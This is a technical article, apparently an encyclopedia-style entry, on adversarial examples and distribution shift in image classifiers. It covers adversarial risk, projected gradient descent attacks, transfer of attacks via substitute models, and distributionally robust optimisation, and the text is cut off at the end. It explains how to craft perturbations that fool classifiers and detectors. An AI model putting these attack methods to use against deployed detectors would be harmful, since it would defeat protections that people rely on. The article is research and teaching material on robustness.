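# Distribution shift and evaluation under worst-case adversarial perturbations

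## What does a test score normally tell us, and what does an adversary change?

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later use it on. An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, that someone makes to an input to cause the model to err. The worst-case perturbation is the permitted change that does the most harm. These perturbations shift the model's data in a way that is hard to reason about, because the adversary chooses each change by looking at the model. Most of the theory and measurements concern image classifiers under small changes to pixels.

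### Learning from a sample

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, x is a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers, and the label is one of ten words such as "airplane", "frog" or "truck". A neural network computes the label from x using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, which are usually written θ.

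A loss function, L(θ; x, y), guides the adjustment. Its value grows as the model with parameters θ does worse on an input x whose true label is y. The common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The cruder 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

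The theory supposes that there is a fixed probability distribution D over pairs of inputs and labels, the natural distribution, and that every example is a draw from it. The quantity that matters is then the expected risk, the average loss over D:

R(θ) = E_{(x, y) ∼ D} [ L(θ; x, y) ]

Nobody can compute this because D is typically unknown, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out. People have only a finite sample of n examples. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the θ that makes the average loss on the sample small, in the hope that the average over D will be small too. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the difference between the two averages the generalisation gap.

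The loss on the training sample tends to underestimate the risk, because training chose θ to minimize that loss. The remedy is to hold some examples out of training and test the model on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. If the test examples are independent draws from D, and nothing about the model depends on them, then the model gets each one right with probability equal to its true accuracy on D. The share of right answers therefore approaches that accuracy as the number of test examples grows.

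The standard error can be used to estimate how near a test score is to the model's true accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n questions that are each marked right or wrong. For a model that gets 95% of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set right, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 94.6% to 95.4%. Few measurements in the study of intelligent systems are this precise, which partly explains why people trust test scores.

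### When the data shift

The precision rests on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same D. Distribution shift violates the "identically distributed" part. One mild kind is covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier learned from one camera's pictures and the manufacturer then fits the car with a different camera. The colours and the blur change, but the correct label for a picture of a stop sign does not. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses a change of camera as its example of a benign shift that can harm a model's accuracy.

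Even a very small shift that nobody designed to fool a model can lower its accuracy by more than the error bars indicate, because the standard error covers only the chance variation in sampling from D. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 existing classifiers on about 2,000 new images from the same large pool that had supplied CIFAR-10. The researchers matched the mix of subjects within each class and followed the original labelling instructions. One classifier that scored 95.0% on the old test set, with the interval of 94.6% to 95.4% computed above, scored 88.5% on the new one, and every other model also lost accuracy. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to a minute difference in the data rather than to years of tuning against the old test set, because the models with the best old scores tended to lose the least, and such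 tuning would have produced the reverse.

### The discoveries of 2013

Some people do set out to fool models. Spammers misspelled telltale words and padded their messages with innocent ones long before anyone wrote down a general method for fooling a model. Two groups published such methods in 2013.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues noted in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that the usual assumption of a stationary distribution fails in computer security because an opponent manipulates the samples. Their main case was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. The attack used gradient descent to repeatedly make the small change to the counts that would most lower the file's maliciousness score, while staying within a set distance of the original file. Because deleting parts of a PDF tends to break it, the attacker could only add keywords. Five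 to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector's parameters, and had to train a substitute on 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because their scores were so flat in places that gradient descent had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards the region of legitimate files, the attack evaded many of the networks too.

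Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, with no attacker in mind. They expected a good classifier to give the same answer after an imperceptible change to a picture. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that made the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel value legal. An exact search is intractable, so they used an approximate optimiser. It found a change that worked for every image they tried, on every network, and the altered pictures, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals.

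One of their networks for reading handwritten digits had a test error of 1.54%. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, reduced its accuracy to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of the images. The network was therefore vulnerable to small changes in particular directions, even though it tolerated larger random ones.

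A linear classifier shows how this can happen, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stressed that linear classifiers have the problem as much as deep networks do. Such a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each of d inputs can move by at most ε, and the weights are of equal size. If the moves have random signs, most of their effects cancel, and the total shifts by about √d times the effect of a single move. An adversary who knows the weights can choose the signs so that every move pushes the total toward an error, which shifts it by d times that effect. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so the adversary's change shifts the total about 55 times as far as a random change with the same limit on each input.

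The harm depended partly on knowing the model. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit networks of the same design on separate halves of the training data. Test images altered to defeat the first network fooled it every time and fooled the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 per pixel raised the second network's error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks therefore shared some weakness, but most of the effect of the original, smaller changes was specific to the network under attack.

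### Perturbation sets and adversarial risk

To turn these findings into a quantity we can measure or minimise, we have to specify what the adversary may do. The perturbation set, S, contains every change δ that the adversary may add to an input. It is nearly always a ball, meaning all changes whose size, as measured by a norm, is at most some ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input, regardless of how many others change.

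Researchers usually use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The adversary may therefore raise or lower all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white moves its three colour values from 0 to 1, which gives an ℓ2 length of √3, or about 1.73. A faint speckle over the whole image and a single bright dot are therefore about the same size in the ℓ2 norm, but only the speckle is within the ℓ∞ limit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a lecture, favours ℓ∞ for images because it stops the adversary from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels and so erasing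 or drawing part of the object.

With S in place, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that most later work uses. Its value for a given model is the adversarial risk:

R_adv(θ) = E_{(x, y) ∼ D} [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The innermost term, L(θ; x + δ, y), is the loss of the model with parameters θ on the altered input x + δ, measured against the original input's label y. The maximum is the largest loss that any change δ in S can produce. The expectation E averages this maximum over pairs (x, y) from the natural distribution D.

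Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary sees the image, its label and the model before choosing δ, and can choose a different δ for each image. If the maximum were outside, the adversary would have to use one δ for all images, which would generally do less harm and never more. The adversary can always leave an image unchanged, so the adversarial risk is never lower than the ordinary risk. With the 0–1 loss, the adversarial risk is the share of examples that the model gets wrong under at least one permitted change, and the adversarial accuracy is one minus that share.

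The formula keeps the label y while altering the input, on the assumption that no change in S turns a cat into a dog. Goodfellow acknowledges that this is a convenience. Paying people to label every attacked image would be slow and expensive, so researchers reuse the original image's label and keep ε small enough for that label to remain correct. He describes this setup as a "toy game" that is valuable for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but that does not model real attacks.

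### What the attacker breaks

The same lecture describes two ways in which an attacker at test time violates the i.i.d. assumption. Test inputs are no longer distributed identically to the training data, because the attacker can supply unusual ones, such as a stop sign with doctored markings. They may also not be independent of one another, because an attacker who finds an input that causes a mistake can send it repeatedly. Adversarial risk accounts for the first violation but not the second. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Goodfellow described the usual measure as an expectation over starting points and a worst case only over the changes applied to them, and concluded that it is "not truly worst case".

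That mixture makes the adversarial risk hard to interpret. Its outer average is over D, as in ordinary learning, so it seems we can estimate it from the same 10,000 test images, with the same formula for the standard error. But an ordinary test score is meaningful because the model is tested on draws from D, and the adversarial risk evaluates the loss at x + δ, which is not a draw from D. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that such points have extremely low probability under the natural distribution, so that an ordinary test set would hardly ever contain one, but that they lie close to virtually every test image. The points also depend on the model. If training had ended with a different θ, the maximum would have occurred at different points, so each model is tested on its own distribution.

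## How does a worst-case objective make the data depend on the model?

The adversary follows a rule that turns each natural example into an altered one, and the model enters through that rule. For a model with parameters θ, define the perturbation map

T_θ(x, y) = x + δ*, where δ* is a perturbation in S that maximizes the loss L(θ; x + δ*, y).

The map takes an image and its true label and returns the image that the adversary would submit. It depends on the label because a change that raises the model's loss when the right answer is "cat" may lower it when the right answer is "dog".

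### The induced distribution

Draw a pair (x, y) from D, replace x with T_θ(x, y), and keep y. The resulting pairs have a distribution of their own, which Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, call the induced distribution, D_θ. The labels occur in the same proportions as in D, and every input lies within ε of the natural input it came from. The adversarial risk from the previous section then turns into an ordinary risk in two steps:

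R_adv(θ) = E_{(x, y) ∼ D} [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

= E_{(x, y) ∼ D} [ L(θ; T_θ(x, y), y) ]

= E_{(x′, y) ∼ D_θ} [ L(θ; x′, y) ]

The first line is the definition, and the second substitutes the change that attains the maximum. The third follows because altering each natural pair and then averaging gives the same number as averaging over pairs that the adversary has already altered. The last expression is the ordinary expected risk with D_θ in place of D.

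Under a worst-case objective, θ now appears in both the loss and the data distribution, so changing the model changes the data as well as the model's predictions. In ordinary learning, θ appears only in the loss, so the data stay the same when the model changes.

The derivation assumes that some allowed change to each input maximizes the loss, and that a single map can assign such a change to every input and still be regular enough to average over. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that such a map exists when the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input, meaning that its value at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby. This condition holds for every continuous loss, including the cross-entropy of an ordinary neural network.

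For a single model, the dependence on θ doesn't make the risk estimate less precise. The adversary perturbs each test image separately, so perturbing 10,000 held-out draws from D gives 10,000 independent draws from D_θ. The usual formula then gives a score of 50% a standard error of half a percentage point. The dependence becomes a problem when the same images are used to evaluate a second model, φ, because its adversarial risk is an average over D_φ rather than D_θ.

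Images made against θ still give some information about φ. Each of them is a permitted alteration of a natural image, so none can do φ more harm than the worst permitted alteration does:

E_{(x′, y) ∼ D_θ} [ L(φ; x′, y) ] ≤ R_adv(φ)

The accuracy of φ on data made against another model can therefore overstate its adversarial accuracy but, apart from sampling error, never understate it.

### Projected gradient descent

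Nobody can compute T_θ exactly for a large neural network, because the loss rises and falls in complicated ways inside the perturbation set. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point x₀ within the permitted range of x, usually a random one, and repeats the update

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇_x L(θ; x_k, y)) )

The gradient ∇_x L gives how fast the loss would rise if each number in the image increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number moves by the same step α towards higher loss. The projection Π then moves any number more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. The attack increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, so a colour value can move 14 levels in total,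 almost the full width of its permitted range of 16.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign of the gradient is the same at every point, so a single step of size ε from the original input reaches the exact worst case. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* applied this step to a logistic regression model (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

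The loss of a deep network is nonlinear within S, so one step can miss the worst point. In the same paper, a digit network trained on single-step adversarial inputs had an error rate of 17.9% on such inputs made against itself and 19.6% on inputs made against an ordinary network. By the inequality above, this could not happen if the single step had found the worst case.

Repeated steps do better, but they do not always lead to the same image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the final points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted range, and the changes that led to them were nearly at right angles to one another. So the random start strongly affects which image the attack returns but has little effect on how high the loss gets. In practice,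 the induced distribution depends on the attack's settings as well as on θ, and a weak attack produces a distribution that is too easy.

### Three classifiers and their data

We can compute everything exactly in a small example. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the input x is a point in the plane drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean y(2, 0) and identity covariance. The examples form two round clouds centred on (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and within each cloud the two coordinates vary independently with standard deviation 1. Only the first coordinate carries information about the label.

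A linear classifier with weights w = (w₁, w₂) answers +1 when w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its answer is right when the margin, y(w·x), is positive. If the clouds have centres yμ, the margin is Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of w, so

accuracy = Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖₂ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Consider the classifiers A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1) and C = (1, 0). On natural data μ = (2, 0), so A and B each score Φ(2/√2) = 92.1% and C scores Φ(2) = 97.7%. A and B do worse because they give weight to the uninformative second coordinate.

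Now let an adversary move each coordinate by at most ε = 1, which is an ℓ∞ limit. With a loss such as cross-entropy, which rises as the margin falls, the worst change is the one that lowers the margin most. A change δ adds y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂) to the margin, so the adversary again moves every coordinate the full distance in its harmful direction:

δ* = −ε · y · sign(w)

The margin then falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), which equals ε‖w‖₁. For C, the second weight is zero, so moving the second coordinate has no effect. We therefore set sign(0) = 0, which leaves that coordinate unchanged.

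Every point with the same label moves by the same amount, so each induced distribution is the natural one with its centres shifted. The attack on A adds −y(1, 1), which moves the centres from y(2, 0) to y(1, −1). The attack on B moves them to y(1, 1), and the attack on C to y(1, 0). The accuracy formula gives the score of each classifier on each distribution:

| Classifier tested | Natural data | Data induced by A | Data induced by B | Data induced by C |
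|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 92.1% | 50.0% | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| B = (1, −1) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| C = (1, 0) | 97.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

On its own induced data, A has w·μ = (1, 1)·(1, −1) = 0 and performs at chance. On the same data, B has w·μ = (1, −1)·(1, −1) = 2, the same as on natural data. The attack on A moves points parallel to B's decision boundary, the line where B's answer changes, so their distance from that line stays the same.

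Each model's adversarial accuracy is its score on the data made against it: 50.0% for A, 50.0% for B and 84.1% for C. If a tester attacked A, saved the altered points as an "adversarial test set" and scored all three models on it, B would come first with 92.1% and C second, even though B is as fragile as A and C is the most robust. A test set made against B would put A first. An adversarial test set therefore measures the adversarial accuracy of only the model it was made against.

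The rule for zero weights also affects the other models' scores. If the adversary had moved C's second coordinate by −y, C would still have scored 84.1%, but its induced distribution would have been the same as A's. In the last column, A would then have scored 50.0% and B 92.1%. When several perturbations are equally bad for one model, the choice among them can determine how every other model scores on the perturbed data.

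### Who moves first

A defender could try to collect adversarial inputs and learn from them as from any other data. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the chance of success depends on the order in which the attacker and defender move.

Suppose the attacker moves first and commits to a procedure that does not depend on the defender's model. The procedure turns draws from D into inputs with a fixed distribution. The defender can run it as often as necessary and train a new model on the output, or train a detector to recognise it. Nothing the defender does changes the distribution, so this is an ordinary learning problem. In the example above, if the attacker committed to the data induced by A, the defender could choose B, which scores 92.1% on those data, the best any classifier can do.

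If the attacker instead acts after reading the defender's parameters, each θ still has a well-defined distribution D_θ, but that distribution changes when the defender changes θ. A defender who switches from A to B now faces D_B and scores 50%, and the samples saved from D_A no longer represent the current attack.

In Goodfellow's example of text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs, the party trying to fool the network moves first. The designer has to publish the distortions, so other people can train networks on them, and by 2013 such networks had broken text CAPTCHAs. Research on defences has often used the opposite order without stating it. A white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model, requires the defender to have moved first. Gilmer and colleagues point to a series of papers on detecting adversarial inputs by their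 statistics. Such detection can work if the attacker has to go first, but Carlini and Wagner later broke many of the proposed detectors with attacks that adapted to them. Gilmer and colleagues think that stating the rules more clearly might have avoided this cycle of detectors being proposed and then broken.

Pydi and Jog analysed the game for two classes and the 0–1 loss, where the adversary may shift the data of each class by up to ε and the defender may divide the input space between the labels in any way. They proved that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves that are best replies to each other, and that with these moves neither player is worse off for going first. In the example, C and its induced distribution form such a pair. No classifier scores above 84.1% on that distribution, and no permitted perturbation pushes C's score below 84.1%, so no classifier has a higher adversarial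 accuracy than C in this example.

The attacker who moves first therefore loses out by committing to a badly chosen distribution, such as the one induced by A. This usually happens in practice, because an attack fixed in advance was typically built to defeat some existing model. Real defenders are also limited to the networks their training methods can find, a restriction the theorem does not cover.

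### Transfer between models

An attacker who cannot read the defender's parameters can train a substitute model, craft inputs that fool it, and submit them to the defender's model. These inputs are drawn from the distribution that the substitute induces, and they "transfer" if they also fool the defender's model. Szegedy and colleagues found only partial transfer between two networks trained on digits.

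The linear case shows why transfer is usually partial. A perturbation made against weights w lowers the margin of another classifier v by ε(v·sign(w)), whereas the worst perturbation for v lowers it by ε‖v‖₁. The ratio of the first reduction to the second is the fraction of the worst-case harm that transfers. This ratio is zero from A to B, one half from C to A, and one from A to C, so transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other.

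Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, begin with a picture much like A and B, in which each of two linear classifiers has an adversarial direction that is harmless to the other. They then proved that a shared direction exists whenever linear classifiers label the same training set correctly. Let w* be the weights of the maximum-margin classifier, the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Standard theory gives w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, a sum over training points with weights αᵢ ≥ 0 that satisfy Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other classifier w·x + b that gets every training point right,

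w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

since each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive and the αᵢ are not all zero. Moving a point with label y in the direction −y·w* therefore lowers the margin of every such classifier, and a large enough move changes all their answers. With high probability, a similar result holds for two classifiers trained on separate samples from one distribution, for most of their training points.

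The theorem guarantees a common direction, but not that a step of size ε along it is enough. In the example, the common direction is the line joining the class centres, which the attack on C also follows. A and B each lose 16 percentage points under that attack, compared with 42 under the attacks designed for them.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that deep networks behave similarly because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. The paper tested this by giving two simpler models images altered to fool a deep digit classifier. When the linear model and the deep network both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Linear behaviour seems to explain a good part of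 why adversarial examples transfer between models, but not all of it.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the perturbations that transferred between two networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, spanned a space of 25 dimensions. The networks' decision boundaries also lay at similar distances from the data along adversarial directions, so a change that pushed an image well past one boundary tended to cross the other. But on a modified version of MNIST in the same paper, adversarial inputs failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, so good accuracy on a shared task does not guarantee transfer. Mądry and colleagues used larger perturbations and found harmful changes that pointed against the local gradient. They concluded that a shared subspace does not capture the full range of attacks.

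The models seem to share ways of responding to inputs rather than internal workings. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each about 95% accurate. Perturbations of the input images transferred between the networks, but perturbations of their internal representations transferred little or not at all.

Training changes the amount of transfer a great deal. Mądry and colleagues trained copies of one network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, some on natural images and some on PGD images. They then tested each kind on images that seven-step PGD had made against itself or against a separately trained copy:

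| Network tested | Unaltered images | Made against itself | Made against an ordinary copy | Made against an adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 64.2% |

The adversarially trained network lost 37 points to the attack on itself, 23 to the attack on its retrained copy and barely one to the attack on an ordinary copy. A tester who had only the ordinary copy's images would have thought it almost immune. (The 0.0% in the first row is lower than the 4.1% beside it, which suggests that seven steps did not always find the worst case for the ordinary network either.)

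Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran a broader comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked small networks of four designs and tested the resulting images on larger networks of eight designs. Each design had ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The adversarially trained targets averaged 48.1% accuracy on images made against ordinary networks and 13.2% on images made against other adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 results show a gap in the same direction.

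The two studies disagree about how well these attacks transfer to ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, images made against adversarially trained copies did an ordinary network little harm. In the ImageNet experiment, such images reduced ordinary networks' accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for images made against other ordinary networks. The set-ups differ enough that both results may be right. Awad and colleagues attacked across different designs, used a method built for transfer, and allowed changes of 16/255, eight times the limit used in training their robust networks. Mądry and colleagues kept to one design and used the same limit for training and attack. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on the same object-level features, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, whereas ordinary networks rely on textures that vary more from one network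 to the next. Their maps of which pixels influenced the networks fit this explanation but do not establish it.

An attacker can also make adversarial examples more likely to fool a model that wasn't used to create them. In an experiment Goodfellow describes, images designed to fool four networks at once reduced the accuracy of a fifth network that wasn't used to between 0% and 6%. Training a substitute to imitate the target's answers also helps, because it moves the substitute's decision boundary closer to the target's.

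A target model's resistance to perturbations built against another model is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reached this conclusion for classifiers of faked media. Attack success depended heavily on which source and target models were paired, and shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer. A low success rate could mean only that the attacker had picked an unsuitable source model.

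## Is the worst perturbation the same thing as the worst distribution?

An attacker who alters images one at a time turns D into the induced distribution D_θ. We could instead imagine an attacker who ignores individual images and replaces D with any distribution from a permitted set. Problems of this second kind are older than adversarial examples. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when the newsvendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and he looked for the order that does best under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit him with pioneering the field that gives their survey its title. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses θ to minimise

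max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_{(x, y) ∼ Q} [ L(θ; x, y) ]

where 𝒬 is a set of distributions, usually a neighbourhood of D. The choice of 𝒬 determines what the attacker can do. For one particular choice, this maximum equals the adversarial risk.

### A distance with a hard limit

A transport plan turns one distribution over inputs into another by specifying how much probability moves from each input to each other input. To find the ∞-Wasserstein distance between D and Q, we measure the longest move in each plan that turns D into Q and take the smallest of these lengths. If the distance is at most ε, we can turn D into Q without moving any probability further than ε.

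The plan must also leave labels alone, so probability on images of cats can move only to other inputs labelled "cat". Let 𝒬_ε be the set of all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of D under this rule. The equivalence is

R_adv(θ) = max_{Q ∈ 𝒬_ε} E_{(x′, y) ∼ Q} [ L(θ; x′, y) ]

The first half of the proof shows that the supremum of the expected loss over distributions in 𝒬_ε is at least the adversarial risk R_adv(θ). The induced distribution D_θ is in 𝒬_ε because the attack moves every input by at most ε and keeps its label, and the previous section showed that the expected loss under D_θ is R_adv(θ).

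The second half shows that no other member of 𝒬_ε does more harm. Take any Q in the set and a plan that turns D into Q with no move longer than ε. The plan pairs each natural input x with one or more destinations x′, all within ε of x and with the same label y. For every such pair,

L(θ; x′, y) ≤ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ; x + δ, y)

because x′ − x is one of the perturbations over which the right-hand side takes its maximum. Averaging over the plan turns the left side into the expected loss under Q and the right side into R_adv(θ). The plan may split the probability at one input among several destinations, but an average over destinations can't exceed the loss at the worst of them.

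These steps are valid under some technical conditions. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, assume that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values, as the 0–1 loss does, so that a worst perturbation exists. For the second half, they start with plans whose longest moves are at most ε + 1/k and let k grow, because the definition of the distance does not immediately give a plan whose longest move is at most ε. Kuhn and colleagues assume that the inputs fill a closed and bounded region, as pixel values do, and that the loss is upper semicontinuous, which ensures that a single map T_θ attains the worst case. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved a version in which the attacker may perturb at random. Their later paper on the definitions of adversarial risk weakened the conditions further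 by showing that in Euclidean space the two risks agree for any Lebesgue-measurable loss, although a map that attains them may not exist.

The worst perturbations therefore produce a worst distribution, though not always the only one. The set 𝒬_ε of permitted distributions depends on D and ε but not on θ, so when the model changes, a different distribution in the same set becomes the worst.

The adversarial risk also bounds the expected loss under every distribution in 𝒬_ε, including those that no attacker designed. If a new camera changes no colour value by more than 8 of the 255 levels, a model's error on the new camera's pictures cannot exceed the model's adversarial risk at ε = 8/255. But the limit applies to every piece of probability, so a shift that is tiny on average can fall outside the set. Suppose the standard deviation of a zero-mean Gaussian rises from 1 to 1.01. The average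 piece of probability has to move only about 0.008, but a piece at z moves to 1.01z, and this distance grows without bound in the tails, so the ∞-Wasserstein distance is infinite and no finite ε covers the change.

Kuhn and colleagues also solve the worst case for a looser set, the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, in which a small share of the probability may move any distance while the rest stays within the limit. With the 0–1 loss, the worst-case error is the adversarial risk plus that share, capped at 100%. If one image in a hundred may exceed the limit, the worst-case error is at most one percentage point above the adversarial risk.

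### Average budgets and changed weights

Most work on distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses other sets of distributions, such as those within a fixed 1-Wasserstein or 2-Wasserstein distance of the original. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The 2-Wasserstein distance uses the root mean square instead of the average. Because both limit the movement across all inputs combined, an attacker can perturb some inputs less and others more.

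For example, a classifier might correctly label four equally likely inputs at distances 0.5, 2, 2 and 2 from its decision boundary. An input on the boundary counts as an error, and the attacker has a budget of 1. Under the ∞-Wasserstein limit, each input can move at most 1, so only the nearest can reach the boundary and the worst error is 25%. The 1-Wasserstein budget limits the average distance moved instead. Moving the nearest input to the boundary uses 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of that budget. The remaining 0.875 is enough to move another 0.875/2 = 0.4375 of the probability a distance of 2, so the worst error is 0.25 + 0.4375 = 68.75%.

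| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker does | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| ∞-Wasserstein distance 1 | Moves the nearest input | 25% |
| 2-Wasserstein distance 1 | Also moves 31% of the probability on the other three | 48.4% |
| 1-Wasserstein distance 1 | Also moves 58% of the probability on the other three | 68.75% |
| Any change of weights | Makes some of the four inputs more common | 0% |

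The ordering of the three Wasserstein rows holds in general. If no probability mass moves further than ε, the average move cannot exceed ε, so every distribution within the hard limit also satisfies the average budget. Khim and Loh conclude that robustness to an average budget is the stronger requirement. A guarantee for the 1-Wasserstein ball therefore covers the adversarial risk, but it can be far too pessimistic.

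They show where the pessimism comes from for linear classifiers with the hinge loss, which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attack raises the average training loss by at most ε‖w‖₁ times the share of examples whose loss is positive after the attack. The increase is therefore zero if every attacked example still has a margin of at least 1. The corresponding bound for an average budget always adds the full ε‖w‖₁.

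Under an average budget, the worst case can also involve moving a few inputs very far. For a convex loss that rises by at most K per unit of distance on an unbounded input space, Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst expected loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius r is the ordinary risk plus rK. Usually no distribution attains this value, but the attacker can approach it by moving an ever smaller share q of the probability a distance of r/q. With r = 1, that could mean moving one input in a thousand by 1,000 units, so far that it no longer resembles the original.

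The last row of the table comes from a different family of sets, defined by an f-divergence, which measures how much the ratio between the probabilities under Q and under D varies. Common examples are the Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences. Under either one, a distribution at a finite distance from D cannot give any probability to an input that D rules out. The attacker can only make existing inputs more or less common, which does not harm a classifier that gets all four inputs right. Such a set is useful for modelling changes in how common different kinds of input are. If a classifier errs on all night scenes and nothing else, and night scenes make up 5% of images, a χ² divergence of about 0.053 is enough to make them twice as common and double the error. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) point out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that Wasserstein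 balls include distributions over inputs that D never produces, and so can represent unseen data.

### What the best classifier can achieve

The view in terms of distributions also gives a formula for the value of the equilibrium that Pydi and Jog found in the two-class game between attacker and defender. If the classes are equally common, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach is

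R* = ½ (1 − U)

Inputs from one class can be matched with inputs from the other class that are at most 2ε away. U is the smallest share of probability that such a matching can leave out. The attacker can move both members of a matched pair to the point halfway between them, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the classifier gets one of the two wrong.

After the attack on classifier C, the two Gaussian clouds from the previous section still differ in 2Φ(1) − 1 = 68.3% of their probability. U is therefore 0.683 and R* is 15.9%, which agrees with C's adversarial accuracy of 84.1%.

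In Euclidean input spaces, the equilibrium exists for classes of any relative frequency. In more general spaces, the proof requires every pair of points to have a midpoint. Otherwise, two inputs could be within 2ε of each other and the attacker might still have no point within ε of both to move them to. With midpoints, the order of moves still doesn't matter, but the theorems guarantee only classifiers arbitrarily close to the best, not a best classifier. If one class is more common than the other, they also don't guarantee a worst distribution for each class.

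Pydi and Jog leave open whether these results extend to more classes or to other losses. The results also depend on the hard limit on each move, since an earlier paper proved that the game has no equilibrium when the attacker is instead penalized for moving inputs.

### A price instead of a limit

Penalties are nevertheless attractive for training, because the hard-limit problem asks for the highest point of a complicated loss surface. Sinha and colleagues let the attacker move an input anywhere, at a price γ per unit of squared distance, while a change of label costs infinitely much. For each example the attacker solves

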